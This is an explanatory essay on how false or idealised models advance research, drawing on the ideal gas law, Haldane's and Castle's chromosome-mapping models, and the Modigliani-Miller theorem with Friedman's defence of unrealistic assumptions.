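# Productive mistakes in research: how false, idealised models clarify questions and how they mislead

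## What makes a mistake in research productive

A productive mistake is a false model or failed proposal whose falsity or failure teaches researchers something usable about their problem. False models are common in science. Physicists calculate how bodies slide on frictionless planes, and geneticists follow genes through infinite populations, though neither exists. The phrase "productive mistake" comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, but philosophers of science were studying how false models can be useful decades earlier.

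The idea of a good mistake goes back to a 1989 memoir by the mathematician Goro Shimura about his friend Yutaka Taniyama. Shimura wrote that Taniyama had a special capability for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Shimura envied this and tried to imitate it, but found it difficult. In 1955 Taniyama posed some questions about elliptic curves, which are curves given by a certain type of cubic equation. MacTutor's *Goro Shimura* recounts that Shimura helped refine these speculations into a definite conjecture. Andrew Wiles later proved enough of the conjecture to settle Fermat's Last Theorem, which had been open since 1637.

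Adam Shimi took up the remark in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety start-up Conjecture. He would not bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he still thought the field was making progress. He argued that research usually advances through inadequate ideas, which people correct, adapt or discard except for a small piece. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, for instance, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's earth-centred system. Shimi then went through seven lines of alignment research, explaining his doubts about each and what he still hoped to get from it.

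A "productive mistake" can be either an error or a deliberate idealisation. Taniyama made errors, in that he believed or suspected something that needed correcting. A physicist who assumes away friction has made no such error, because she knows the friction is there. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, calls assumptions like hers "strategic falsehoods" and distinguishes them from errors, lies and hypotheses. People give up a hypothesis when they find that it is false, but knowing about friction doesn't lead them to give up the frictionless plane.

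It is harder to explain why a deliberately false model is productive than why a refuted conjecture is. Researchers at least learn from a refutation that the conjecture is false. A physicist who models a plane as frictionless already knows that the model is false, so anything she learns must come from elsewhere, such as the size of the gap between her calculation and a measurement.

### A gas of point particles

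Take some carbon dioxide in a sealed flask. The carbon dioxide is the target, which is the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* for the part of the world that a model represents. The model is an imaginary gas. It consists of a vast number of identical particles that have mass but no size, move at random, exert no forces on one another and bounce off the walls without losing energy. Such a gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly:

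PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature, n the amount of gas in moles and R a constant. Real carbon dioxide molecules take up room and attract one another, but the gas nearly follows the law when it is thin enough.

The assumption that the molecules have no size is an idealisation, meaning that the model's users know it to be false of the target. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) describes idealisation as distortion that scientists introduce on purpose. Mäki prefers to reserve the word for assumptions that push a property to an extreme such as zero or infinity, which this one also does by setting the molecules' size to zero.

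Abstraction, unlike idealisation, leaves features out without asserting anything false about them. The ideal gas law, for example, has no term for the colour of the gas or the shape of the flask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about where abstraction ends, and some, including Nancy Cartwright, also use the word for neglecting a cause that affects the outcome. The stricter usage is more helpful for judging models because it distinguishes omitting a feature from saying something false about it. On that usage, physicists who set the attraction between molecules to zero are idealising.

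An approximation is an inexact description of the target itself. "The pressure in the flask is about nRT/V" is an approximation because it describes only the real gas. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) argues that an idealisation introduces a second system, whose properties serve as an inexact description of the first. Norton insists on the difference because physicists often arrive at the second system by taking some quantity to a limit, and the limit can have unexpected or even contradictory properties. In that case they have a usable approximation but no imaginary system to reason about.

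According to the encyclopedia's summary, Ronald Laymon holds that a conclusion about the imaginary gas carries over to a real one if the real gas behaves more like the ideal as its properties get closer to it. A gas that an experimenter thins out step by step meets this condition. Mäki adds that a physicist who writes "volume of the molecules = 0" need not be asserting it. She may mean that the volume is negligible for her purpose, that the law applies only to gases for which it is negligible, that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable, or that a later version will put the volume back. Each of these claims can be true even though the assumption is false, but each can also be wrong. At high pressure, for example, the volume of the molecules is not negligible.

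### Three reasons to idealise

The philosopher Ladyman points out that a flask contains too many molecules for physicists to follow each one using Newton's laws. Physicists who ignore the molecules' size and the forces between them to get an answer at all are practising what Weisberg calls Galilean idealisation, and they expect to restore the missing detail later. Ernan McMullin had made a similar expectation a requirement; *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* summarises his view that such simplifications are acceptable if scientists can replace them, at least in principle, as their science progresses.

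A physicist may also leave out the size of the particles and the forces between them permanently. To explain why halving the volume of a thin gas doubles its pressure, she needs little more than the fact that particles in a smaller box strike the walls more often. Weisberg calls this minimalist idealisation, in which the model contains only the core causes of the phenomenon. Michael Strevens, whom Rice (2019) discusses alongside Weisberg in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, holds that even the false parts of such a model indicate which features of the real gas make no difference to the result, so putting the forces back would not improve the explanation.

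An engineer might treat the same carbon dioxide as particles when she calculates its pressure and as a continuous fluid when she calculates its flow through a pipe. The two descriptions contradict each other, but she keeps both because neither serves all her purposes. Weisberg calls this multiple-models idealisation.

Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, hold that each of the three kinds of idealisation has its own justification. A Galilean therefore treats the assumption of zero force as something to correct later, while a minimalist can leave it in place, though both write down the same equation. This gives some support to Mäki, who prefers to speak of different functions of idealisations rather than different kinds. Walmsley (2018), in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, finds the minimalist category too minimal and argues that the multiple-models category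 misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which scientists run many models side by side. Neither dispute changes the practical consequence that critics of an idealisation have to know what its users want from it before they can call it a fault.

### Seven ways of being false

A good reason for idealising does not guarantee that anyone will learn from the model. In *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*, an essay first published in 1987, the philosopher William Wimsatt listed seven ways a model can be false, the first five roughly in order of seriousness. Some of the examples here are his and the rest are standard cases.

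1. The model holds only locally, and people apply it too widely. A spring stretches in proportion to its load until the load is heavy enough to deform it permanently.
2. The model is an idealisation whose conditions never occur in nature, though real cases come near them. Wimsatt mentions point masses.
3. The model is incomplete. It lacks one or more causes but represents the others roughly as they are. The ideal gas lacks the attraction between molecules.
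4. The gap distorts the causes that remain, so that modellers see connections that do not exist or miss connections that do. An ecologist who leaves out the weather may conclude that two species help each other, when both merely thrive in warm years.
5. The whole picture is wrong, down to things that do not exist. Chemists once attributed heat to caloric, a weightless fluid whose particles repelled one another.
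6. The model is phenomenological: it fits the data and involves no claim about what produces them. Wimsatt cites the virial equation, which extends the ideal gas law with a series of correction terms.
7. The model fails to fit the data, and this may be all that anyone knows. Nineteenth-century physicists could calculate the ratio between the two heat capacities of nitrogen, one taken at constant pressure and the other at constant volume. For molecules that spin and vibrate they got about 1.29. Measurements gave 1.40.

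A single model can be false in several of these ways, as the ideal gas is. Wimsatt expects the most from idealised and incomplete models. He thinks that merely local models, and those in which an omission distorts the remaining causes, should sometimes be instructive too. Phenomenological models he considers rarely useful for correcting errors, since they tend to be exercises in fitting curves. He sees little use in a wholly wrong picture or a bare failure of prediction. (He also drew up a list of twelve uses for false models, most of which he illustrated from early genetics.)

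The history of caloric suggests that this ranking is a little too simple. Sadi Carnot still thought of heat as a fluid, caloric, when he worked out in 1824 that the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it runs. Rudolf Clausius kept this result in 1850 but rejected Carnot's assumption that an engine uses up no heat. He could do so because that assumption could be separated from the rest of the argument. How wrong a model is seems to matter less than whether its users can find out where it is wrong. Wimsatt himself gives this condition the most weight.

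### Finding the faulty assumption

Wimsatt's condition is that researchers can localise a model's errors, meaning they can trace an error to a particular assumption or part using the available experiments and methods of analysis. They can then fix that part and keep the others.

The ideal gas meets the condition rather well. At moderate pressures carbon dioxide pushes on its container less hard than the law predicts, and at very high pressures it pushes harder. The errors differ in sign because they have different sources. Attraction between the molecules holds them back from the walls and so lowers the pressure, while the room that they take up leaves them less space to move in and raises it. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals published an equation with a separate correction for each:

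(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant a represents the strength of the attraction between molecules, and b the space that a mole of them takes up. Both differ from gas to gas, and when both are zero the equation reduces to the ideal gas law. A single pressure reading that departs from that law would not be enough to separate the two corrections, so physicists need readings over a range of pressures and a mechanical picture of how each assumption affects the result.

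Some philosophers would say that this kind of repair should not be possible. The Duhem-Quine thesis, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, is in Wimsatt's wording the claim that a theory or model "meets its experimental tests wholesale", so that scientists must accept or reject it whole. If assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ jointly imply a prediction that fails, at least one of them is false, but the failure does not show which. This problem held physicists up when they tried to explain the heat capacities of nitrogen. Their calculation rested on a picture of the molecule, a statistical rule for sharing out energy among its motions, and Newtonian mechanics, and for decades they could not tell which was wrong. The fault turned out to be in Newtonian mechanics, which quantum theory replaced.

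Wimsatt calls the thesis a mythology. He replies that scientists revise their models piece by piece every day, just as engineers find faults in integrated circuits and mechanics find them in cars. He also borrows an argument about evolution from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection can alter one trait without altering many others only because traits are partly independent. Without that independence, evolution by small modifications could not happen.

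This shows that people often localise errors, which refutes the claim that they never can, but not the logical point. A mechanic finds the bad part by swapping it and starting the engine again, and a modeller can do the equivalent only with an assumption that she can vary, or test, while the others stay fixed. She can also blame the wrong part of the model. According to Wimsatt, when a model fails because its assumptions about the environment are crude, scientists who explain a system by its components tend to add more detail about the components. An adjustable constant can hide the error altogether, because some value of it will often make the model fit. Wimsatt notes that modellers of evolution seldom check whether that value occurs in nature.

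Rice's objection goes further than the Duhem-Quine thesis, because he doubts that there is always a separate faulty part to find. His main example is the ideal gas law, and he thinks there is no real answer to what it would look like without its idealisations. Physicists assume that molecules do not interact and that their velocities are statistically independent so that they can use certain mathematical tools, such as the theorem that sums of many independent quantities follow a bell curve. Without these assumptions the tools no longer apply, and no accurate part of the model is left that could provide the explanation.

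Van der Waals's equation counts against this to some extent, since it corrects two of the six assumptions on Rice's own list, the ones about molecular size and forces. Rice could fairly answer that the other assumptions remained, including the Newtonian mechanics that failed for heat capacities, so the corrected model was still false throughout. On that reading, errors can be localised to varying degrees, and a model may allow correction in some places but not others. Luo and Chua (2026) make a related argument in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, using examples from physics. They argue that philosophers have set too strict a standard for checking idealisations, and that physicists can justify an idealisation without fully reversing it.

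The chief attraction of Wimsatt's condition is that researchers can ask in advance whether they would be able to trace an error. Otherwise, calling a mistake productive relies heavily on hindsight. Taniyama's errors, for example, lay in the right direction judging by a theorem that came later. A commenter on Shimi's essay noted that many great ideas in the history of science looked like garbage at first, but presumably so did many bad ones. Did the great ideas have any recognisable qualities at the time? Another commenter pointed out that people who need to solve one particular problem need more than an idea that turns out to be useful for something.

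Wimsatt's condition only partly answers the commenter. A modeller can state every assumption, know how to test each one, and still spend years on a question that arises only inside the model. What else, besides hindsight, distinguishes a productive false model from a misleading one?

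## How the errors of a false model point to a missing cause

Geneticists began to map genes on chromosomes in 1911, and over the next nine years they learned a good deal from false models of the chromosome. The models' predictions were wrong in a regular pattern, which showed that the models left something out.

A fruit fly gets one chromosome of each pair from its mother and the other from its father. Genes on the same chromosome tend to pass to the offspring together, which geneticists call linkage. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who ran the fruit-fly laboratory at Columbia University, found that linkage was usually incomplete. Hermann Muller, a member of his group, described one of the crosses in *The Mechanism of Crossing-Over* (1916). The female flies had the genes for red eyes and stunted wings on one X chromosome and those for white eyes and long wings on the other. With complete linkage, their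 offspring would have shown only those two combinations. About 42 per cent showed a new one, either red eyes with long wings or white eyes with stunted wings. This percentage is the recombination frequency, R. For the genes for white eyes and yellow bodies, R was only about 1 per cent.

Such numbers did not fit Mendel's theory as geneticists then understood it. They expected two traits either always to stay together (an R of zero) or to combine at random (an R of 50 per cent). Bateson, Saunders and Punnett found the first intermediate case in 1906, and for some years nobody could explain it. Morgan proposed in 1911 that the two chromosomes of a pair wind around each other and exchange corresponding segments before they separate. Each point of exchange is called a crossover, and the farther apart two genes lie, the more often a crossover falls between them.

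### From frequencies to an order of genes

Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, realised in late 1911 that these differences could yield a map. According to a Macmillan genetics textbook, he worked out the method in one evening. If genes lie in a line, the distance between A and C must be either the sum or the difference of their distances from a third gene, B. Suppose, as in Muller's illustration, that A and B recombine in 20 per cent of offspring and B and C in 10 per cent. Then A and C should recombine in 30 per cent if B lies between them, and in 10 per cent if C lies between A and B. A breeder who measures the third frequency therefore learns the order:

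R(AC) = R(AB) + R(BC) when B is in the middle

R(AC) = R(AB) − R(BC) when C is in the middle

Sturtevant published a map of six genes on the X chromosome in 1913, in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*. The map's distances were theoretical, since nobody could see a gene. One map unit was the distance over which he expected 1 per cent recombination. He warned that a chromosome might break more easily in some places than in others, so the map could have the right order but the wrong spacing. Geneticists confirmed this after 1934, when they began matching genes to the visible bands on the giant chromosomes in the fly's salivary glands.

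For genes far apart, the largest of the three frequencies fell a little short of the sum of the other two, and the shortfall grew with the distance. This error led Sturtevant to propose one cause that the rule of simple addition had left out, double crossing-over. If the chromosomes cross between A and B and again between B and C, then A and C still end up on the same chromosome, and a breeder who follows only those two genes counts no crossover.

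### Haldane's perfectly flexible chromosome

In 1919 the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how large the shortfall should be for an imaginary chromosome (the paper is reprinted in his *Selected Genetic Papers*, 1990). He supposed that the chromosome was "perfectly flexible" (Wimsatt writes "infinitely flexible"), so that a crossover at one point has no effect on the chance of another nearby. Haldane knew that real chromosomes were different, because breeders had already found fewer double crossovers than this assumption implies.

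Let D be the average number of crossovers in a stretch of chromosome. Haldane named the unit of D the morgan, so a map unit is a hundredth of a morgan. Now cut the stretch into a very large number N of equal pieces. Each piece has a chance of D/N of containing a crossover, whatever happens in the others. As N grows without limit, the probability of exactly k crossovers approaches

P(k) = Dᵏe^(−D)/k!

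The genes at the two ends recombine only when the number of crossovers between them is odd, because every second crossover undoes the one before. R is therefore the sum of the odd terms:

R = e^(−D)(D + D³/3! + D⁵/5! + …)

The series in brackets equals (e^D − e^(−D))/2, which gives the Haldane function:

R = 0.5(1 − e^(−2D))

R almost equals D when D is small but approaches 0.5 as D grows, so genes at opposite ends of a long chromosome pass to the offspring as if they were on different chromosomes.

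Haldane also modelled the chromosome as a straight, rigid rod, on which double crossovers never happen and R equals D. Observed frequencies fell between the values given by the rigid and flexible models. For white and bar, two genes affecting the eye, the rigid model gives an R of 54.4 per cent and the flexible one 39.8 per cent, while breeders had observed 43.6 per cent. He had no theory of a partly rigid chromosome, so he fitted a curve to the fruit-fly data, D = 0.7R − 0.15 ln(1 − 2R), and remarked that it probably had no theoretical meaning.

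| Map distance D, in morgans | R on a perfectly flexible chromosome | R on Haldane's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| 0.234 | 0.187 | 0.214 |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.390 |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.494 |

### Interference between crossovers

The flexible chromosome can serve as a baseline model, one that deliberately omits a factor so that departures from its predictions reveal that factor. Wimsatt uses it this way with Muller's data on six genes on the X chromosome. Neighbouring genes in this set were at most 15.7 map units apart, close enough that Muller could ignore double crossovers between them and add the shorter distances to get longer ones. In his data, R increases as fast as D up to about 23 map units (Wimsatt gives both 23.4 and 23.7). On a flexible chromosome, R would be only 18.7 per cent at that distance.

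Muller's flies thus had far fewer double crossovers than independent crossovers would produce. A crossover seems to prevent others close to it, an effect geneticists call interference. Wimsatt also estimates how far this effect extends. Even without interference, a breeder would not notice the shortfall at very short distances, and Wimsatt judges that the flexible curve departs visibly from the straight line at about 5 map units. Muller's data do so at about 23. The difference, 18 or 19 map units, is roughly the distance over which one crossover suppresses another.

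This figure is rough, because it depends on what counts as a visible departure. At 5 map units the flexible curve lies only a quarter of a percentage point below the line. If a breeder could notice only gaps of at least a full point, the curve would visibly depart at about 10 units, and the estimate would drop to 13. Interference also has no sharp boundary. Haldane reported that breeders found 21 per cent of the double crossovers expected under independence for three genes spanning about 24 map units, and 58 per cent for three genes spanning about 41 units.

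Sturtevant had proposed interference in 1913, before Haldane's work, when he followed a third gene between two others. He found no double crossovers over short distances and fewer than expected over 34 map units. To see the shortfall, he needed only the rule that the probabilities of independent events multiply. Morgan's group seems never to have used Haldane's function in the disputes of 1919 and 1920, and the comparison with Muller's data is Wimsatt's. The history therefore supports a slightly weaker claim than the reconstruction might suggest. Even a rough assumption of independence was enough to expose the missing cause, and the exact function made it possible to quantify it.

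Because Haldane had derived his function from a mechanical picture, it was fairly clear which part to change. Stiff chromosomes resist sharp bends, and this alone could keep crossovers apart. Other geneticists had suggested that the chromosomes form loops of a typical length. Haldane objected that such loops should make double crossovers unusually common between genes two typical crossover spacings apart, and nobody had seen this.

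The mechanism was much harder to find than the effect. Wimsatt notes that it varies from case to case and that a gene pair's position relative to the centromere, the point by which a dividing cell pulls the chromosome, matters a great deal. None of the early models included this position. *Tests of hypotheses on recombination frequencies*, a paper revised in 1985, used data from a mould, the fruit fly and the mouse to rule out the Haldane function and two of its successors. Geneticists had learned from the errors of the flexible-chromosome model that a cause was missing and about how far it reached, but they needed other evidence to identify it.

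### Castle's wire model

In 1919 the American geneticist W. E. Castle attacked the linear map because he thought Morgan's group had gone too far beyond the data. He doubted that a complicated organic molecule would have the form of a simple string, and he distrusted both double crossing-over and interference. He also objected that some maps were more than 50 units long although no recombination frequency exceeded 50 per cent. Here he misunderstood map distance, which includes the crossovers that a breeder misses.

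Castle proposed making the distance between two genes proportional to R, the observed frequency of recombination between them. If R(AC) is less than R(AB) + R(BC), three wires cut to these lengths form a triangle. He joined such triangles into a three-dimensional model of the X chromosome, which did not require unseen crossovers. Sturtevant, Bridges and Morgan replied in May 1919 with *The Spatial Relations of Genes*, and Castle returned to the subject that November in *Are Genes Linear or Non-Linear in Arrangement?*

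Muller gave the fullest answer in 1920, and Wimsatt reconstructs it. Muller built a figure for his six genes by Castle's rules, from the frequencies for nearest and next-nearest neighbours. It came out flat, with a bend at one gene, and the two end genes were 49.3 units apart. The observed frequency was 41.6. If Muller bent the figure further to correct the longest distance, the shorter ones became too short. A third dimension would not have helped either, because turning part of the figure out of the plane can only move the ends farther apart. (Castle's own model contained several bent wires, each of which marked a wrong prediction.)

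Haldane's function and Castle's figure both gave wrong numbers, but Haldane's error was much more useful to geneticists. His recombination frequencies were too low by an amount that at first grew with distance, as they would be if he had allowed for too many double crossovers, and he could change his stated assumption about how crossovers occur. Castle's distance between the end genes was 7.7 units too large. In principle, a geneticist could learn about double crossovers from this discrepancy too, but only by already thinking in terms of chromosomes that cross. Within his own scheme, Castle could adjust only the wires, and a bend in a wire did not correspond to anything in the fly. He suggested two physical interpretations of his figure, but they contradicted each other, and Morgan's group showed that neither would produce the distances he wanted.

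Castle had reason to be cautious, because interference could look like a patch added to save the linear map from its failed predictions. But Morgan's group had ways to check it. A breeder who follows a third gene between two others can count double crossovers directly. Morgan, Sturtevant and Bridges (1920), in *The evidence for the linear order of the genes*, also complained that Castle had ignored their strongest proof, which built the map from distances so short that no double crossovers appeared.

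Wimsatt concludes that a research programme that looks for mechanisms does better than one that stays close to the data. One episode cannot establish this in general, and later work on mapping gives some support to the second approach. Several geneticists returned to formulas without a mechanism because the formulas fitted well and were convenient for complex breeding experiments. Joseph Felsenstein, who published one in 1979, pointed out that new discoveries about recombination could make a mechanical model irrelevant, whereas his own was "practically invulnerable to disproof". Such a formula may suit a breeder who only wants predictions, but it is open to Wimsatt's complaint about curve fitting.

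### Twelve uses of false models

Three of the twelve uses on Wimsatt's list concern causes that a model leaves out. Researchers can subtract the large effects that an incomplete model captures, so that smaller ones become visible. They can use the model's errors to estimate the size of the missing factor. They can also use a simpler model as a standard for judging claims about how an omitted factor affects other models. Wimsatt illustrates this last use with an argument that Morgan's group could have made against Castle. Wimsatt used Haldane's function to convert Muller's data into the data that flies without interference would have produced, and then built Castle's figure from the result. The figure curled round on itself and placed some distant genes closer together than nearer ones. Castle's model therefore depended on interference, which he wanted to do without, even more than his opponents'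 model did.

Another five uses help researchers to build and check better models:

- A simple model can be the first in a series of increasingly realistic ones, as Sturtevant's additive map was.
- It can be an easier place to settle a question about complex models. Muller's flat figure for six genes counted against three-dimensional figures for many more.
- Two false models can mark the ends of a range in which the real case lies, as the rigid and flexible chromosomes did.
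- A false model can suggest the form of an equation to fit to data, which may in turn suggest a mechanism.
- It can be a limiting case that later models must reproduce. Some later mapping functions turn into Haldane's when their users remove interference.

A suggestive but incorrect model can also make researchers slower to accept their favourite explanation, by showing them another, and can prompt new tests of an established one. In 1917 Richard Goldschmidt proposed that genes leave the chromosome to do their work in the cell and then return, sometimes to the matching place on the partner chromosome. If so, an exchange at one gene should not affect its neighbours. Sturtevant pointed out that crossing-over moves whole segments, so neighbouring genes should move together, and the data showed that they did. Calvin Bridges, a colleague of Sturtevant's, added that if 1 per cent of genes changed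 places in one generation, Goldschmidt's forces should send 99 per cent of those back in the next. Breeders saw no such reversal. According to Wimsatt, nobody seems to have made Sturtevant's test before Goldschmidt proposed his model.

The remaining two uses involve comparing several models. Researchers can look for conclusions that hold across a family of models with different false assumptions, or they can model systems that do not exist to explain those that do. Wimsatt asks why no species needs three sexes to reproduce. Suppose that an animal has a chance of one half of meeting another fertile animal in time. With two equally common sexes, its chance of finding a mate is 1/4. With three, it would have to meet a member of each of the other two sexes, and the chance would be 1/36. With four, it would be 1/512. A three-sex species would therefore be at a disadvantage, though this does not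 explain how two sexes arose.

### When a baseline model fits

A baseline model's failures can point to a missing cause, but Wimsatt warns against concluding from a good fit that the omitted factor does not matter. His example is neutral models in evolutionary biology. A neutral model usually leaves out natural selection, and biologists compare its predictions with nature to find out whether they need selection to explain what they see.

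David Raup and his colleagues generated artificial family trees in which chance alone decided when species arose and died out. The trees looked much like real ones. Raup's group concluded that selection among whole species need not have shaped the real trees, but acknowledged that selection could still act at lower levels. For instance, a species might have died out because selection had made it too specialised to survive when its habitat disappeared.

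Motoo Kimura, James Crow and others predicted patterns of molecular variation by assuming that selection does not act on the variants, and their predictions resembled what biologists found in nature. But Wimsatt suggests that selection may be why most mutations are harmless. It could have favoured spare copies of genes, for example, or a genetic code in which several sequences specify the same building block of a protein.

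Stuart Kauffman simulated random networks of genes that control one another and found that nearly all of them shared certain features. He argued that organisms have such features in spite of selection. However, he had given each gene an average of two inputs, partly because he considered the shorter cycles of such networks an advantage. Selection might therefore have favoured that type of network in the first place. His networks also lost good connections through mutation, which led him to doubt that selection could maintain a large network. Wimsatt and Jeffrey Schank ran similar simulations in which a connection contributed more to survival the more genes depended on it. Their networks lost connections too, but after 1,000 to 5,000 generations they still had almost all the connections on which many genes depended.

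Wimsatt says a good fit usually shows only that the omitted factor makes no difference that would distinguish the models being compared. At a distance of 5 map units, for example, the flexible chromosome predicts an R of 4.8 per cent, and a chromosome with complete interference gives 5.0. Although interference is strongest at short range, the baseline model fits almost perfectly there because double crossovers would be so rare that their absence hardly changes R. A breeder who followed only the two end genes would have to count more than 30,000 flies before the difference reached twice the standard error. With a third gene in the middle, 10,000 flies would make the effect fairly clear, since independent crossovers would produce about six doubles and complete interference would produce none.

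## How assumptions in economics and political philosophy raise questions or hide answers

Economists have a baseline model of their own in the Modigliani-Miller theorem of 1958, which is about how companies raise money. A company can sell shares, whose owners receive whatever profit is left over, or it can borrow and owe its lenders fixed interest. Lenders accept a lower return than shareholders because they take less risk. Finance specialists in the 1950s therefore tended to think that a moderate amount of debt made a company more valuable. Modigliani and Miller (1958), in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, argued that in an idealised market it makes no difference. If nobody pays tax, bankruptcy costs nothing and everyone has the same information, then

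V = S + D = X/ρ

Here V is the total value of the company, S the value of its shares and D the value of its debt. X is the expected yearly profit before interest, and ρ is the return that investors require from a debt-free company in the same line of business. The amount of debt does not appear on the right-hand side. Merton Miller explained the idea in court in 1997 with a joke, which Gifford (1998) quotes. A pizza man asks the baseball player Yogi Berra whether to cut his pizza into quarters, and Berra asks for eight pieces because he is hungry.

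### The arbitrage proof

The proof compares two companies that always earn the same profit. Suppose that each expects to earn 10 a year and that ρ is 10 per cent, so each should be worth 100. Company U has no debt. Company L owes 40 at 5 per cent and pays 2 a year in interest. (These are figures from one of Modigliani and Miller's own illustrations, divided by 100.)

Now suppose that investors overvalue L at 110, which makes its shares worth 70. Someone who owns a tenth of those shares has 7 invested and receives a tenth of the profit less 0.2, her part of the interest. She can do better by selling the shares, borrowing 4 at 5 per cent and buying shares in U worth 11. She gets 11 per cent of the same profit and again pays 0.2 in interest. Other investors will do the same, which lowers the price of L and raises that of U until the two companies are worth the same.

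If investors undervalue L at 90, a shareholder in U can sell shares worth 10 and buy a ninth of L's shares and a ninth of its debt. She receives as a lender the interest she pays as a shareholder, so she gets a ninth of the whole profit instead of a tenth. Economists call this kind of trade arbitrage. It works whatever she thinks about risk, provided she prefers more money to less and can borrow as cheaply as the company.

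Cheap debt doesn't make L more valuable because its shareholders require a higher return, which exactly offsets the saving. After interest, they expect 8 a year on shares worth 60, a return of 13.3 per cent. They require more than 10 per cent because the lenders get paid first, which makes the shares riskier.

### What the false assumptions led economists to ask

If debt does change the value of real companies, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false for them. This narrowed the search for an explanation, which Modigliani and Miller began themselves. They noted that a few bad years could force a sound company into liquidation, so companies with heavy debts might sell at a slight discount. Owners who had found a very good investment might not want to issue new shares at a price that did not yet reflect it. Managers might dislike debt because lenders can restrict what they do.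 And if companies could borrow more cheaply than individuals, debt might add some value, though Modigliani and Miller expected investment trusts to remove most of this advantage.

Each of these remarks became a research topic. In 1973 Alan Kraus and Robert Litzenberger modelled the balance between the tax advantage of debt and the cost of bankruptcy. In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling studied conflicts of interest, such as the temptation for the owners of an indebted company to gamble with their lenders' money. In 1984 Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf studied unequal information between managers and investors. Investors suspect that managers issue shares when the shares are overpriced, so announcing new shares lowers the price, and companies may prefer to use their own cash or borrow.

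Tax is the easiest case to work through. In many countries a company can deduct interest from its taxable profit but cannot deduct payments to shareholders. Let t be the tax rate and r the rate of interest. The shareholders and lenders together receive

(X − rD)(1 − t) + rD = X(1 − t) + trD

The first term on the right is what a debt-free company would pay out after tax. The second is the tax that the company saves each year. If the debt is permanent and the saving is as safe as the interest itself, investors will value it at trD/r, or tD. This gives

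V(levered) = V(unlevered) + tD

where "levered" means that the company has debt. With pre-tax earnings of 10 a year, a tax rate of 25 per cent and a discount rate of 10 per cent on after-tax earnings, a debt-free company is worth 7.5/0.10 = 75. Debt of 40 adds 0.25 × 40 = 10, and the value rises to 85.

Modigliani and Miller got this wrong in 1958. They assumed that investors discount all of a company's after-tax income at one rate, which gives 80 here if the interest rate is 5 per cent. They corrected this in 1963, after recognising that the tax saving depends on the fixed interest and is safer than the profits. The error was easy to repair because it affected only one step of the argument.

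The corrected formula has the implausible consequence that a company's value keeps rising with debt until debt finances the whole company, which is then worth 100 and owes no tax. Most companies borrow far less. Economists took the discrepancy as a sign that debt has costs the formula leaves out, and many looked for those costs in bankruptcy and conflicts of interest.

Economists have not agreed on how much companies should borrow. The assumptions of the Modigliani-Miller theorem can fail in so many ways that economists can find a reason for almost any amount of debt. The theorem gave them a list of effects to measure, but they still have to work out how large each one is. Modigliani and Miller also told readers that the assumptions were "drastic simplifications" that others could now relax.

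### Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman had given a bolder defence of false assumptions in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Some empirical studies had concluded that firms do not try to maximise expected profits, and critics used this against theories that assume they do. Friedman answered that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, and that unrealistic assumptions are no fault if those predictions succeed. He even claimed that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because a significant theory explains much with little and so has to leave out most of the circumstances.

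One of his examples was an expert billiards player. An observer can predict the player's shots by supposing that he works out the angles with complicated formulas, although he doesn't. Similarly, firms might behave as if they maximised profits because those that don't tend to go out of business.

Friedman was right that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would be unusable, because it would have to include many irrelevant facts about the traders. Mäki replies that Friedman's argument confuses telling the whole truth with telling nothing but the truth. An economist can leave out the colour of a trader's eyes without saying anything false about how the trader sets prices.

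Friedman also compared profit maximisation to the vacuum in Galileo's law of falling bodies. The law works well for a cannonball in air and badly for a feather, and physicists keep it even though air exists. But Mäki argues that profit maximisation corresponds to gravity rather than to the vacuum. Physicists assume a vacuum to set air resistance aside and study gravity, and economists set other motives aside to study profit maximisation. If firms have no tendency to maximise profits, the cause that the theory is meant to describe doesn't exist.

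A prediction can also succeed for the wrong reason. For example, simulated traders who bid at random can bring a market close to the price that theory predicts for rational traders. This matters most when someone uses the theory to choose a policy, because a new tax or regulation may change the conditions that made the earlier predictions correct. The economist then has to know why firms behaved as they did.

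Mäki nevertheless thinks that Friedman's essay contains a better argument than the one it is famous for. Friedman also wrote that a theory typically asserts that some forces are important for a class of phenomena and others are not. An economist who sets the unimportant forces to zero is then claiming that they have little effect, and other people can check that claim.

### Three meanings of one assumption

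Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, distinguished negligibility, domain and heuristic assumptions, and traced Friedman's position to a failure to tell them apart. Mäki built on this distinction in his account of what a modeller may mean by setting a quantity to zero.

Take the sentence "the company pays no tax".

- As a negligibility assumption, it means that tax makes no appreciable difference to the question of debt. For the company in the example this is false, since debt of 40 adds 10 to a value of 75.
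- As a domain assumption, it means that the theory covers only companies that pay no tax, perhaps because they have large past losses to set against their profits. This may be perfectly true, but the theory then has no bearing on the others.
- As a heuristic assumption, it is a promise of a later version with tax in it.

An author can switch between the three readings of an assumption without noticing. Suppose she writes "assume for simplicity that the company pays no tax" and proves that debt does not affect its value. Her readers take this as a first step. In her last paragraph she advises companies not to worry about their debts, which would be reasonable only if tax were negligible. When a critic mentions tax, she answers that the theorem was about untaxed companies. Each of her statements is defensible on some reading of the assumption, but no single reading supports both the proof and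 the advice.

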